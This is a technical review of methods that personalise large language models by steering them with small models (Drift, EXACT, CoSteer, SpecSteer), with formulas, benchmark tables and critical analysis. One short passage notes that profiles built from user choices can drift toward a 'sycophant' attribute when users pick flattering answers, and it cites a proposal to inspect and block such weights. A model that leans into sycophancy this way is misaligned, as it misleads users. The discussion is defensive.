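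Suppose an exclamation mark is a candidate for the next token, and its log-ratios in the small model are −0.4 for "concise", 1.0 for "emotional" and −0.5 for "formal". With the weights from the example, the sum is −0.34 − 0.43 − 0.14 = −0.91. A strength of 2 makes this −1.83, which multiplies the token's probability by 0.16 before renormalising. Although "concise" has the largest weight, most of the effect comes from the other two attributes. Because the weight on "emotional" is negative, tokens that the "emotional" prompt makes more likely are penalised.

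Using all 41 attributes at every token would be slow, so Kim and colleagues estimate a weight for each attribute, then generate text using only the seven with the largest absolute weights.

### Predicting what a user will choose

Kim and colleagues first tested whether the weights predict choices that weren't used to compute them. PRISM has too few choices per person for some of these tests, so they also built a dataset called Perspective. They had GPT-4 Turbo score responses as each of ten written personas, such as an experienced construction consultant, would. This produced an average of 7,645 examples per persona.

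On these personas, Drift with 50 examples predicted choices better than reward models of similar size trained on 500. The small models were Llama 1B and Gemma 2B. With fewer than 500 examples, the trained reward models stayed below 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. An 8B reward model trained on a persona's full data exceeded 85%. Drift improved sharply up to 100 examples and then levelled off, as expected for a model with so few adjustable numbers.

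With 40 examples, the reward models were close to guessing the six PRISM users' choices, while Drift still did better than chance. Kim and colleagues report that Drift reached 70% accuracy for one of these users with 50 examples. They also gave GPT-4 Turbo what PRISM users had written about themselves and their preferences, and it predicted about 57% of choices correctly. This supports their view that people's choices show preferences their descriptions leave out, though a short self-introduction is a poor test of how well people can describe their tastes.

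Having a broad list of attributes seems to matter more than scoring each one accurately. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with five attributes from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. Although these scores came from purpose-built data, they predicted users' choices less well than the prompted scores did. Cutting Drift's list to ten attributes reduced accuracy a little on the personas and slightly more on PRISM, which suggests that real people's preferences take more attributes to describe than those of a persona written in a paragraph.

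The weights are also readable. One PRISM user, who said they used language models only for language learning, had an average difference of 1.46 on "concise", −1.19 on "old-fashioned" and −1.09 on "proverb". Kim and colleagues point out that archaic English and proverbs would hinder a learner. That explanation is sensible, but most people would probably reject an assistant that talks in proverbs. Predicting each user's choices with another user's weights would show how much of a profile is specific to that user.

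### Writing for personas, with models as judges

For the generation test, Kim and colleagues estimated each persona's weights from 100 examples, then steered Llama 8B with the 1B model and Gemma 9B with the 2B model. Two judges, GPT and a reward model trained on the persona's full data, compared each response with one from the unsteered large model. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won, so 0.50 means no improvement.

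| Method | Llama, reward model | Llama, GPT | Gemma, reward model | Gemma, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Best of ten samples | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

PPO made the large model worse because it optimised responses for a reward model trained on 100 examples, too few to make it reliable. Picking the best of ten samples relied on the same reward model. The closest competitor, which scored 0.55 to 0.56, was a trained method that used Drift's estimated weights for the five HelpSteer2 attributes.

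Drift's lead is clear, but no user took part in this test. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the examples, the reward model learned from those labels, and another GPT judge applied the same personas. The two columns for each model are therefore not independent checks, and a bias shared by GPT models would raise the scores in both. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a proper evaluation would require the people who supplied the preferences to judge the new responses as well. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that Drift "significantly outperforms" standard training from human feedback, but in the published version they describe its performance as "comparable".

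For real users, the only evidence is sample outputs, and these are mixed. A PRISM user who liked to hear opposing views asked about the American Civil War. The unsteered response promised a neutral overview, while the steered one offered the Confederate or the Union point of view. The language learner had preferred a one-sentence answer to a question about whether governments hide UFO sightings. Both responses opened with the same caveat and then listed reasons, even though "concise" was this user's strongest preference. Length may be hard to steer one token at a time because it depends on a few early decisions, such as whether to start a list.

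### Costs and limits

With seven attributes, the small model makes eight predictions for every token, one for each attribute and one under the neutral prompt. Based on the models' nominal sizes, eight passes through a 1B model take about as much computation as one pass through the 8B model it steers, so Drift roughly doubles the computation for the Llama pair and nearly triples it for the Gemma pair. The passes can run in parallel, which limits the delay, and the extra computation would be minor relative to that of a large model with several hundred billion parameters.

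Estimating the weights takes little compute by comparison. Fifty choices require scoring 100 responses once under each of 42 prompts. A new choice only adds to the running sums, so the profile can change with the user's taste without retraining.

Steering made the large model's predictions less certain. Its average next-token entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, rose from 0.27 to 0.63 bits, equivalent to going from 1.2 equally likely options per token to 1.5. Some rise is unavoidable, because a large model usually gives one token nearly all the probability and a correction has to make others more likely. Those others include poor tokens as well as ones that suit the user. Kim and colleagues recommend sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens, and their tests sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability.

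A prompt may also fail to bring out its attribute. Kim and colleagues reply that unreliable attributes are unlikely to be among the final seven. This is true of a prompt that changes nothing, since its scores stay near zero. But a 1B model told to be "meritocratic" might become consistently more formal, and the "meritocratic" attribute could then get a high weight that reflects formality. This would not hurt prediction, but it would mislead anyone reading the profile.

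Readable profiles are also useful for safety. The list of attributes includes "sycophant" and "conspiracy", and a user who keeps picking flattering answers will raise the weight on "sycophant". Kim and colleagues suggest checking the weights and blocking such attributes before they affect any text.

They also concede that conventional training may overtake Drift when a user's data are plentiful, which fits the early levelling-off in the prediction tests.

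### EXACT: a different profile for each request

Drift gives each user one set of weights for all subjects. In *EXACT*, Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) argue that a user's preferences change with the subject. In one of their examples, the same person preferred a short summary of a Reddit post about a visiting father but a long, detailed summary of a post about a relationship. Adding up score differences across such choices would cancel out both preferences.

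EXACT uses nearly the same attributes as Drift but stores a separate set for each past request. For every recorded choice, it looks for the three attributes that, when added to the prompt, most favour the preferred response over the rejected one:

log P(preferred, request plus attributes) − log P(rejected, request plus attributes)

The neutral prompt doesn't affect which attributes score best, because its probabilities are the same whichever attributes the program tries. Testing every trio from 42 candidates would take 11,480 evaluations per choice. EXACT instead picks the best single attribute, then the best one to add to it, then a third, which takes 123 evaluations. On choices where Yu and colleagues could also run the full search, this shorter search reached 90% to 97% of the best possible value.

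When a new request arrives, EXACT finds the most similar past request and appends that request's attributes to the prompt, for example "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic". The large model then writes as usual, without a small model or logit arithmetic. Finding the match takes about 5% of the total time. EXACT is less flexible than Drift because an attribute is either in the prompt or absent, so the profile cannot record that a user dislikes emotional answers or cares about brevity twice as much as formality.

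Yu and colleagues tested EXACT against Drift on PRISM and on people's choices between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled ten users at a time and repeated this three times. These are the shares of unseen choices that each method predicted correctly, in percent:

| Data and large model | History in the prompt | Trained reward model | Drift | EXACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Llama 8B | 57.2 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 66.6 |
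| PRISM, Gemma 9B | 59.3 | 58.9 | 61.3 | 65.9 |
| PRISM, Qwen 7B | 54.8 | 49.6 | 56.2 | 66.4 |
| Summaries, Llama 8B | 57.5 | 54.2 | 58.7 | 65.1 |
| Summaries, Gemma 9B | 63.6 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 7B | 54.0 | 60.8 | 55.6 | 60.3 |

EXACT beat Drift in all six settings, by 5 to 10 points. In five of the six, Drift did slightly better than putting the user's past choices in the prompt. Drift's accuracy was well below the 70% that Kim and colleagues report for one user, but a typical PRISM user here supplied only about 16 choices to learn from.

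Most of EXACT's advantage seems to come from matching attributes to the request. When Yu and colleagues applied a single set of attributes to all of a user's requests about summaries, accuracy fell to between 54% and 57%, slightly below Drift's. A version of Drift with separate weights for different subjects might therefore close much of the gap. The matching can be coarse. For one user, EXACT matched ten test requests to just two past ones.

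Some of the difference between EXACT and Drift may reflect the size of the scorer, because EXACT scored responses with the 7B to 9B models themselves, while Drift used models of 0.5B to 2B. The PRISM test sets also contain only about four choices per user, or 40 per sample of ten users. With so few choices, chance alone should shift the average by several points between samples, yet the reported standard deviations are mostly below one point.

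In the generation test, Gemini 3 Flash read each user's past choices and judged each method's new summaries against the base model's. With Llama, Gemma and Qwen as base models, EXACT won 73.8%, 78.2% and 72.1% of comparisons, and Drift won 68.3%, 66.3% and 68.9%. With 15 requests for each of ten users, only the Gemma difference is large enough to rule out chance with much confidence. Drift also ran at a strength of 1, half the strength Kim and colleagues used. It still won about two-thirds of comparisons based on real people's histories, which is useful support from a rival team, although the judge was again a model.

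In these tests, predicting users' choices more accurately did not reliably lead to better writing. On the summaries with Gemma, the trained reward model predicted choices less accurately than Drift (54.3% against 58.2%) but won slightly more comparisons (67.3% against 66.3%). *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) reports the same disconnect on a larger scale, using a benchmark that contains text the users wrote. Methods whose prediction accuracy differed by 20 points produced almost equally good text. Once the model had at least 3 billion parameters, putting the user's data in the prompt beat every reward-guided method, by about 3 points of ROUGE-1 at 7 billion. The large models that Kim and colleagues steered have more than 3 billion parameters, but their generation test did not include this method.

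## CoSteer: personal context stays on the user's device

Putting a user's data in the prompt can work well, but if the large model runs in the cloud, every request sends the user's profile or past writing to the provider. *CoSteer*, which researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China and Huawei released in 2025 and revised in February 2026, instead puts that text in the prompt of a small model on the user's device, so the large model receives only the request.

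### How the device chooses a token

One test case concerns Martin Reynolds, an invented estate agent of 57 who plays golf every Wednesday, does DIY at weekends and likes to work anecdotes about both into his writing. He wants an invitation to a charity event. His request goes to the cloud, while his profile and past letters stay on his device. The two sides then repeat four steps for every token:

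1. The cloud model computes logits from the request and the text so far, and sends them to the device.
2. Meanwhile, the device runs the small model twice, once with the request alone and once with the profile and past letters as well.
3. The device combines the three predictions and picks a token.
4. It sends the token to the cloud, and both models add it to the text.

The cloud therefore receives the finished text one token at a time, but never the profile or the small model's logits. The text can still reveal private facts, and *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) measures this kind of leak. CoSteer can also pair models with different vocabularies by converting between the two vocabularies.

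### An inner loop for every token

So far this is the shared formula with a prompted small model. CoSteer adds a loop that adjusts the combined prediction 20 times before the device picks a token. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) designed the loop in *Amulet* for a single model with the user's preference in its prompt. The loop uses follow-the-regularised-leader, an algorithm from online learning, which studies how to make repeated decisions and learn from each round. In each round, the algorithm chooses whatever would have scored best over all the rounds so far, less a penalty for moving too far.

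Write c(v) for the correction, log P(v) − log G(v), and Nₜ(v) for the combined prediction after t iterations. The loop starts from the large model's own prediction, so N₀ = L. The score, or utility, of token v under the prediction from iteration i is

uᵢ(v) = α × (log Nᵢ(v) − log L(v)) + β × c(v)

Here α and β are weights, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty β. The β term rewards tokens that the user's information makes more likely. The α term rewards tokens whose probability has already risen above what the large model gave them, so it amplifies the change the loop has made so far.

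From the total utility, the loop subtracts two penalties. One is tλ × KL(Nₜ, L), for moving away from the large model, and the other is (1/η) × KL(Nₜ, Nₜ₋₁), for moving away from the previous iteration. The argument that solved the single-penalty problem in the first section also solves this one:

log Nₜ(v) = [u₀(v) + … + uₜ₋₁(v) + tλ log L(v) + (1/η) log Nₜ₋₁(v)] / (tλ + 1/η) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Because the solution is explicit, each iteration takes only arithmetic on lists of numbers already on the device.

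### Twenty iterations amount to one strength

The small model's two predictions stay fixed while the loop runs, so later iterations add no new information. A short induction shows that they can only change the strength of the correction.

Suppose that every iteration before t has produced the large model's prediction plus some multiple of the correction:

log Nᵢ(v) = log L(v) + sᵢ × c(v) + constant

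This holds at the start, where s₀ = 0. The utility uᵢ(v) is then (αsᵢ + β) × c(v) plus a constant, which is again a multiple of the correction. Now substitute both expressions into the update. The log L(v) terms have a combined weight of tλ + 1/η, which the divisor cancels, and everything else is a multiple of c(v). So iteration t has the same form, with strength

sₜ = [tβ + α(s₀ + … + sₜ₋₁) + sₜ₋₁/η] / (tλ + 1/η)

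With CoSteer's default settings (α = 2, β = 1, λ = 2 and η = 10), the strength is 1/2.1 = 0.476 after the first iteration and (2 + 0.952 + 0.048)/4.1 = 0.732 after the second. The table shows later iterations and the effect of each strength on the sign-off example from the first section, in which the large model gave "Cheers" a probability of 0.10.

| Iterations | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
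| Strength | 0.48 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 2.58 |
| Probability of "Cheers" | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

A single step at strength 1.78 would therefore give the same distribution as the 20 iterations for every user, text and token, because the strength depends only on the four settings and the number of iterations. According to the published equations, the 20-iteration version just steers more strongly, although *CoSteer* interprets its higher scores as a sign that complex personalisation needs iterative refinement.

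Under the default settings, α equals λ, so the amplification offsets the growing penalty and the strength keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of iterations. If α were smaller than λ, the strength would level off at β/(λ − α). If α were larger, it would grow faster, roughly in proportion to the number of iterations raised to the power (α − λ)/λ. The number of iterations therefore also controls the strength, though less conveniently than a multiplier would.

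The same induction applies to the original loop in Amulet. In most of its tests, scores peaked between 40 and 80 iterations and then fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the loop overfits to an imperfect measure of the user's preference, but a strength that keeps growing would also make scores fall.

### Checking the algebra against the experiments

Some of the published results fit this account well. LightCoSteer is a variant that stops after one iteration, so its strength at the default settings is 0.48. Together with the unsteered large model and the full method, it makes a small experiment on strength. These are the scores for Qwen2.5 7B, steered by the 1.5B model, on the LongLaMP writing tasks:

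| Version | Strength | Abstracts, ROUGE-1 | Reviews, ROUGE-1 | Reddit posts, ROUGE-1 | Reddit posts, METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 0 | 39.81 | 30.15 | 27.64 | 21.49 |
| LightCoSteer | 0.48 | 41.79 | 31.46 | 27.33 | 21.89 |
| CoSteer | 1.78 | 42.98 | 32.72 | 25.93 | 22.84 |

The values in every column rise or fall steadily as the strength increases. On abstracts, a quarter of the strength produces more than half of the gain. On Reddit posts, one measure improves with strength and the other worsens, so whether more strength helps there depends on which measure one trusts.

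The results of an ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, also fit the equation. Without the α part, nothing amplifies the correction, so the strength stays close to 0.5 however long the loop runs, and that version scored close to LightCoSteer. In separate tests, performance fell noticeably when α or β went above 3. The equation predicts this too, since the strength after 20 iterations would be about 23 with an α of 5 and about 9 with a β of 5.

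Setting λ to zero removes the penalty for moving away from the large model. The strength should then jump to 10 after one iteration and 230 after two, at which point the large model would have almost no influence on the text. The ablation's "without KL" scores don't show such a breakdown. That row may instead drop the penalty for moving away from the previous iteration, which would leave the strength at 1.80 and change almost nothing.

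The tests of individual settings raise similar doubts. Raising λ from 2 to 5 should cut the strength from 1.78 to about 0.31, below LightCoSteer's, yet *CoSteer* describes performance as flat over that range. Varying η from 2 to 20 should barely matter, because the strength only moves between 1.73 and 1.79, but the reported scores oscillate once η exceeds 10. The metric, ROUGE-L, could be noisy enough to explain this, or the code may differ from the printed equations. Running LightCoSteer at strength 1.78 would help show which. The experiments always took the most probable token, so if the code follows the equations, the output should match CoSteer's apart from rare rounding differences.

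### Results for five model pairs

The main experiments compare CoSteer with the small and large models on their own, each with and without the personal context. CoSteer is meant to replace the large model with context, which requires sending the context to the cloud. The other three are realistic alternatives, and the small model with context is the most important of them because anyone who can run CoSteer can also run it.

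On CoGenesis, the benchmark that includes Reynolds, GPT-4o read each user's profile and past writing and graded how personal the responses were, from 1 to 10:

| Large and small model | Small, no context | Small, context | Large, no context | CoSteer | Large, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B | 6.21 | 7.63 | 7.63 | 8.50 | 8.61 |
| Qwen2.5 32B and 7B | 7.63 | 8.61 | 7.87 | 8.64 | 8.76 |
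| Llama 8B and 1B | 6.55 | 7.52 | 7.13 | 7.73 | 8.44 |
| Qwen3 8B and 0.6B | 6.64 | 7.79 | 7.99 | 8.65 | 8.96 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 6.64 | 7.79 | 8.22 | 8.56 | 9.03 |

CoSteer scores higher than all three realistic alternatives in every row. It closes 87% to 89% of the gap between the large model without context and the large model with context for the Qwen2.5 pairs, and 42% to 68% for the other pairs. The large models score well even without the context, partly because the requests contain hints of it. Reynolds, for instance, mentions his "bi-monthly volunteering work and personal charm" in his request.

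For the pair of 32B and 7B models, the advantage over the small model is only 0.03. A user whose device can run a 7B model would get an equally personal response from that model alone, without the cloud or the loop. *CoSteer* marks this improvement as statistically significant, but with standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.58, a gap of 0.03 could be significant only if the two methods' scores were almost perfectly correlated across requests.

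CoSteer's weakest result was with the Llama pair. The personalisation score was 0.60 higher than that of the large model without context, but GPT-4o's grade for overall quality fell from 7.69 to 7.29. The researchers suggest that a 1B model can fail to pick out what matters in a long personal context. Steering then passes the small model's mistakes on to the large model.

### Stated preferences

In another set of tests, the personal context was a single stated preference for a concise, creative, uplifting or verbose answer. The researchers drew 200 questions from each of four datasets, and a reward model scored how well each answer matched the preference. The table shows scores averaged over the four preferences.

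| Large and small model | Small, no context | Small, context | Large, no context | CoSteer | Large, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B | 0.558 | 0.673 | 0.705 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
| Qwen2.5 32B and 7B | 0.705 | 0.827 | 0.707 | 0.824 | 0.842 |
| Llama 8B and 1B | 0.636 | 0.775 | 0.695 | 0.851 | 0.841 |
| Qwen3 8B and 0.6B | 0.575 | 0.631 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 0.575 | 0.631 | 0.761 | 0.760 | 0.847 |

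Steering with the 0.6B model had practically no effect on the large models, even though the small model responded to the preferences when it wrote alone (its average rose from 0.575 to 0.631). The same model helped with personal writing, so it may be better at picking up details from a profile than at showing how an uplifting answer differs from an ordinary one. Its results here are hard to reconcile with the researchers' argument that small models do comparably well on simple preferences because large ones tend to over-align with them.

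The 7B model alone again scored about as well as the 32B model it steered. It did better on "creative" (0.888 against 0.859) and on "concise" (0.769 against 0.727), where steering barely improved on the 32B model without context (0.723). On "verbose", the steered model scored 0.853, beating both the 7B model alone and the 32B model that was given the preference directly (0.819).

These differences make sense if the strength is well above 1. Steering that strongly can exaggerate a preference, but an overly verbose response still counts as verbose. This may also explain why the steered Llama model outscored the Llama model with the preference in its prompt on every preference except "concise", and Drift also had trouble with brevity.

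None of these preferences is private, and the same four applied to every question, so a provider could offer them as menu options. The tests show whether a small model can steer a large one to follow an instruction, but CoSteer is useful in practice only when the user wants to keep the context on the device.

### Writing that users really produced

LongLaMP is closer to that situation. The small model received the five past texts by the same person that a retrieval program ranked as most relevant. CoSteer had a higher ROUGE-1 score than the large model without context for all five pairs on abstracts, four on reviews, and only two on Reddit posts. It also beat the small model, with or without context, in 10 of the 15 cases.

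Steering the 32B model with the 7B one gave the best results. Compared with the 7B model given the context, it raised ROUGE-1 by about one point on each task and METEOR on reviews from 22.42 to 26.51. On abstracts and reviews, it also outscored the 32B model given the context directly, perhaps because the 7B model gains more from such context than the 32B model.

The Reddit results may not be reliable, whether they show a gain or a loss. When a 0.6B model steered the 32B Qwen3 model, *CoSteer* reports that ROUGE-1 fell from 29.01 to 26.75. Lv and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CoSteer, later ran the same method with the same pair of model sizes and reported a rise from 29.46 to 31.26. The unsteered scores are close, but the effects of steering have opposite signs and differ by about four points. Differences in retrieval or prompts might account for this. Whatever the cause, small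 ROUGE gains on this task are weak evidence about the method.

### What human readers thought

Because ROUGE is a crude measure, the researchers also asked five doctoral students in language processing to rate the overall quality and personalisation of ten texts from each LongLaMP task on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Version | Quality: abstracts | Quality: reviews | Quality: Reddit posts | Personalisation: abstracts | Personalisation: reviews | Personalisation: Reddit posts |
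|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no context | 3.85 | 3.45 | 3.20 | 3.70 | 3.25 | 3.05 |
| Small, context | 3.95 | 3.70 | 3.35 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 3.50 |
| Large, no context | 4.30 | 4.15 | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.40 | 3.55 |
| CoSteer | 4.30 | 3.90 | 4.10 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 4.15 |
| Large, context | 4.45 | 4.30 | 4.15 | 4.00 | 4.05 | 4.25 |

On average, CoSteer raised the large model's personalisation score from 3.58 to 3.95 and barely changed its quality score, which went from 4.13 to 4.10. The small model with context wrote texts that were nearly as personal as CoSteer's, at 3.70, but clearly worse in quality, at 3.67. The raters' judgments support the basic idea better than the automatic scores do, because the raters found the small model's texts more personal and the large model's better written.

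Steering raised personalisation by 0.60 on Reddit posts but by only 0.10 on abstracts, as one would expect, since abstracts are the least personal of the three kinds of text. It also made reviews more personal, but their quality fell by 0.25. The large model with context scored higher than the steered model on both personalisation and quality in all three tasks.

Thirty texts are a small sample, and the raters were judging the style of strangers. The reported averages are all multiples of 0.05, which is unusual for means of 50 whole-number grades, so the researchers probably rounded them. The difference of 0.10 on abstracts could easily be chance. The difference of 0.60 on Reddit posts is more convincing, although the paper doesn't report how closely the raters agreed.

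### When the context is poor or irrelevant

A real device will sometimes retrieve the wrong material. To simulate weak retrieval, the researchers replaced their retrieval program with BM25, an older method that matches words instead of meanings. With the 7B and 1.5B Qwen2.5 pair, CoSteer's ROUGE-1 changed by less than one point on all three tasks, and on abstracts it rose from 42.98 to 43.08. Retrieval quality apparently mattered little, at least when all the candidates were the user's own texts of the right kind.

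They then gave the models examples from the wrong task, such as product reviews when the request was for an abstract. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

| Version | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, no context | 39.81 | 30.15 | 27.64 |
| Small, irrelevant context | 34.91 | 22.15 | 22.68 |
| CoSteer, irrelevant context | 39.59 | 30.45 | 24.71 |
| Large, irrelevant context | 38.43 | 31.69 | 25.48 |
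| CoSteer, relevant context | 42.98 | 32.72 | 25.93 |

When the context was irrelevant, steering did no serious harm on abstracts or reviews. *CoSteer* attributes this to the large model, whose fixed predictions keep the text on track when the small model is misled. The cancellation in the formula should also help, because reviews unrelated to the request should change the small model's predictions less consistently. But on Reddit posts, irrelevant context left the steered model almost three points below the large model alone, so a device would do better to turn steering off when it finds no useful context.

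This test is also a partial control for the main results. The ROUGE-1 gain on abstracts disappears entirely when the examples come from another task, so it doesn't come from merely adding text to the small model's prompt. But an abstract by another researcher would show the small model the format just as well as one by the same author. Swapping users within a task would show how much of the gain comes from personal context, and the LaMP results on email subjects suggest that part of it may not.

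### Speed and computation

CoSteer requires a round trip over the network for every token. The large model alone wrote 23.9 tokens a second, and CoSteer wrote 9.4. CoSteer takes roughly 105 milliseconds per token, of which the cloud model takes about 40, the network another 40 and the loop 25. The small model needs about 30 milliseconds, but it runs while the device waits for the cloud, so it adds no delay.

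LightCoSteer reached 13.7 tokens a second by running only one iteration. If the published equations describe the code correctly, LightCoSteer with its strength set to 1.78 would produce the same text as CoSteer about 45% faster. Lv and colleagues measured similar speeds in their own comparison, with 22.6 tokens a second for the large model alone, 16.0 for LightCoSteer and 9.7 for CoSteer.

Steering looks better in terms of total computation, because the large model never reads the personal context. With a context of 10 tokens, CoSteer needs 1.21 trillion operations, more than the 0.96 trillion needed to give the context to the large model. At 100 tokens it needs 1.35 trillion instead of 1.74 trillion, and at 1,000 tokens it needs 2.98 trillion instead of 9.98 trillion. Steering therefore reduces computation by about 70% for someone with pages of past emails, but not for a user with one short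 preference. Much of the remaining computation runs on the user's device and uses its battery.

To avoid some of the round trips, the researchers built AdaCoSteer, which stops steering partway through a response. Once the probability of the large model's top token has stayed above a threshold for several tokens in a row, the large model writes the rest in the cloud without steering. The researchers based this on their observation that the two models' predictions converge as a text goes on. AdaCoSteer raised the speed to 20.7 tokens a second, close to that of the large model alone.

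However, AdaCoSteer lost most of CoSteer's benefit. On abstracts, it kept a little over a third of CoSteer's gain in ROUGE-1 (40.97, compared with 39.81 for the large model alone and 42.98 for CoSteer). On reviews, it scored 29.94, slightly below the large model's 30.15. The stopping rule is a poor fit for personalisation because a large model can give a very high probability to a word that the user would never choose. For example, AdaCoSteer may have stopped steering by the end of an email, leaving the large model to sign off with "Regards" when the user would write "Cheers".

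## SpecSteer: the small model drafts and the large model checks

CoSteer is slow because the cloud and the device exchange messages for every token. In SpecSteer, which Lv and colleagues released in March 2026, the small personalised model drafts several tokens on the user's device, and the large model in the cloud checks them all at once. The two sides combine their predictions with the shared formula only when a token fails the check.

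### Speculative decoding

Drafting and checking come from speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model without changing what it writes. The technique first appeared in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) developed it independently in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. A fast small model drafts a few tokens. The large model then computes its own prediction at every drafted position in a single pass, which takes about as long as writing one token. If the drafting model gave token v a probability of D(v), the program accepts it with probability

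min(1, L(v) / D(v))

If the large model gives a drafted token half the probability that the small model does, the program accepts it half the time. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from the residual, which is max(0, L(v) − D(v)) rescaled to add up to one, where L(v) and D(v) are the large and small models' probabilities for token v. The residual compensates for tokens that the small model drafts too rarely, so the finished text follows the large model's probabilities exactly.

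Chen and colleagues measured speedups of 1.9 to 2.5 times when a 4B model drafted for the 70B model Chinchilla. The gain depends on how often the large model accepts the drafted tokens. If it accepts each token of a five-token draft with probability 0.8, one run of the large model yields 3.7 tokens on average. At a probability of 0.35, it yields only 1.5, which may be too few to make up for the time spent drafting.

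### Why personal details fail the standard test

Suppose someone asks for a message arranging dinner, and their past messages show that they always eat at Gino's (a name from Lv and colleagues' illustration). The draft reads "Let's meet at". Treating the name as one token, the small personalised model gives "Gino's" a probability of 0.80. The large model, which has no access to the past messages, gives it 0.002. The name therefore passes the standard test with probability 0.002 / 0.80 = 0.0025, or once in 400 attempts. When it fails, the replacement will be something generic, such as "the restaurant".

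The test is working as designed here, because it is meant to reproduce what the large model would have written alone. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect in *Answer-Only Disclosure* by hiding a random six-digit code in each of 48 documents and asking for it. A 0.5B model that could read the documents gave the code 47 times. When the same model drafted for a 7B model that saw only the question, the code never appeared in an answer, although it still reached the cloud in some of the rejected drafts.

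Frequent rejections also remove the speed advantage. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained only the drafting model on people's general preferences. The share of drafted tokens accepted fell from 33% to 8% for one pair of models and from 42% to 13% for another. In Lv and colleagues' test with personal context, the large model accepted 29% to 40% of drafted tokens, depending on the task, and the system ran at 0.98 times the large model's normal speed.

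### The ratio test

SpecSteer changes the distribution that the test aims to reproduce. The target is now the steered prediction at strength 1:

N(v) = L(v) × P(v) / (G(v) × Z)

The drafts come from the small personalised model, so the standard rule would accept a token with probability min(1, N(v) / P(v)). Substituting the target gives

N(v) / P(v) = L(v) / (G(v) × Z)

The personalised probability P(v) has cancelled. The cloud can compute L(v) and G(v) by running the large model and a copy of the small generic model, without the user's data. It cannot compute Z, whose sum includes the personalised probability of every token. SpecSteer replaces Z with a constant k, 0.5 by default, and accepts a token with probability

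min(1, L(v) / (k × G(v)))

If the small generic model gives "Gino's" a probability of 0.001, the ratio is 0.002 / (0.5 × 0.001) = 4, and the name always passes. Both models give the name a low probability because neither has the user's messages, and dividing one probability by the other cancels the effect of that missing information.

The test can still catch ordinary mistakes. Suppose the request says that the dinner is on Saturday, but the small model drafts "Friday". The small generic model tends to make the same mistake and gives "Friday" a probability of 0.20, while the large model gives it 0.01. The ratio is 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.20) = 0.1, so the cloud rejects the word nine times out of ten.

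The large model can correct mistakes it can detect from the request and the text so far, but it can't check personal facts. If the small model misread the messages and drafted "Marco's" instead of "Gino's", the wrong name might be just as improbable under both models as the right one and would pass just as easily.

The cancellation also works only at strength 1. At any other strength s, a factor of P(v)^(s − 1) remains, so the cloud would need the personalised probability. Lv and colleagues varied the strength only for replacement tokens and did not change the acceptance rule.

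### What each machine computes and sends

SpecSteer repeats these steps until the text is complete:

1. The device runs the small personalised model, drafts several tokens and sends their ID numbers to the cloud.
2. The cloud runs the large model and the small generic model on the draft and applies the ratio test to each token in order.
3. For tokens that pass, the cloud sends back a one-bit confirmation.
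4. At the first failure, the cloud subtracts the small generic model's logits from the large model's and sends the 32 highest results. The device adds the small personalised model's logits and picks a replacement.

The last step, which Lv and colleagues call steering recovery, uses the shared formula to choose the replacement. Drawing the replacement from the large model alone would lose the user's information just where the two models disagree.

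SpecSteer requires the provider to host the generic version of the small model, whereas CoSteer runs both versions on the device. In return, SpecSteer's device sends only token numbers, and one round trip can cover several tokens. Yuan and colleagues studied a related protocol in which the cloud drafts and the device decides. They estimated that, with a network delay of 100 milliseconds per round trip, working in blocks of up to eight tokens cut the communication time for a maths answer from 29.6 seconds to 5.4.

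Sending only 32 values could leave out words that matter to the user, such as "Gino's". As published, the rule ranks tokens by how much more likely they are under the large model than under the small generic model, even if they are very unlikely under both. A word with a probability of one in a million under the large model and one in a billion under the small one would rank far above "Gino's". In a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, such words could fill the list. Ranking by the large model's probabilities would keep them out, but it could also leave out "Gino's", because the cloud has no information about which unlikely words matter to this user. SpecSteer's scores would be surprising if its replacements came from a list of very unlikely words, so the experiments may have used a different ranking or the full vocabulary.

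### Why the output only approximates the target

Exact speculative sampling would use the true Z at each token and draw replacements from the residual max(0, N(v) − P(v)). SpecSteer uses a constant in place of Z and draws replacements from N itself. Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026) say in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* that a similar shortcut is common in ordinary speculative decoding, and they also class it as approximate.

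The sign-off example from the first section, where Z is 0.74, shows the effect. This table gives the probability of each sign-off when SpecSteer samples both drafts and replacements:

| Constant k | Drafts accepted | Regards | Cheers | Sincerely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.74 | 81% | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 62% | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
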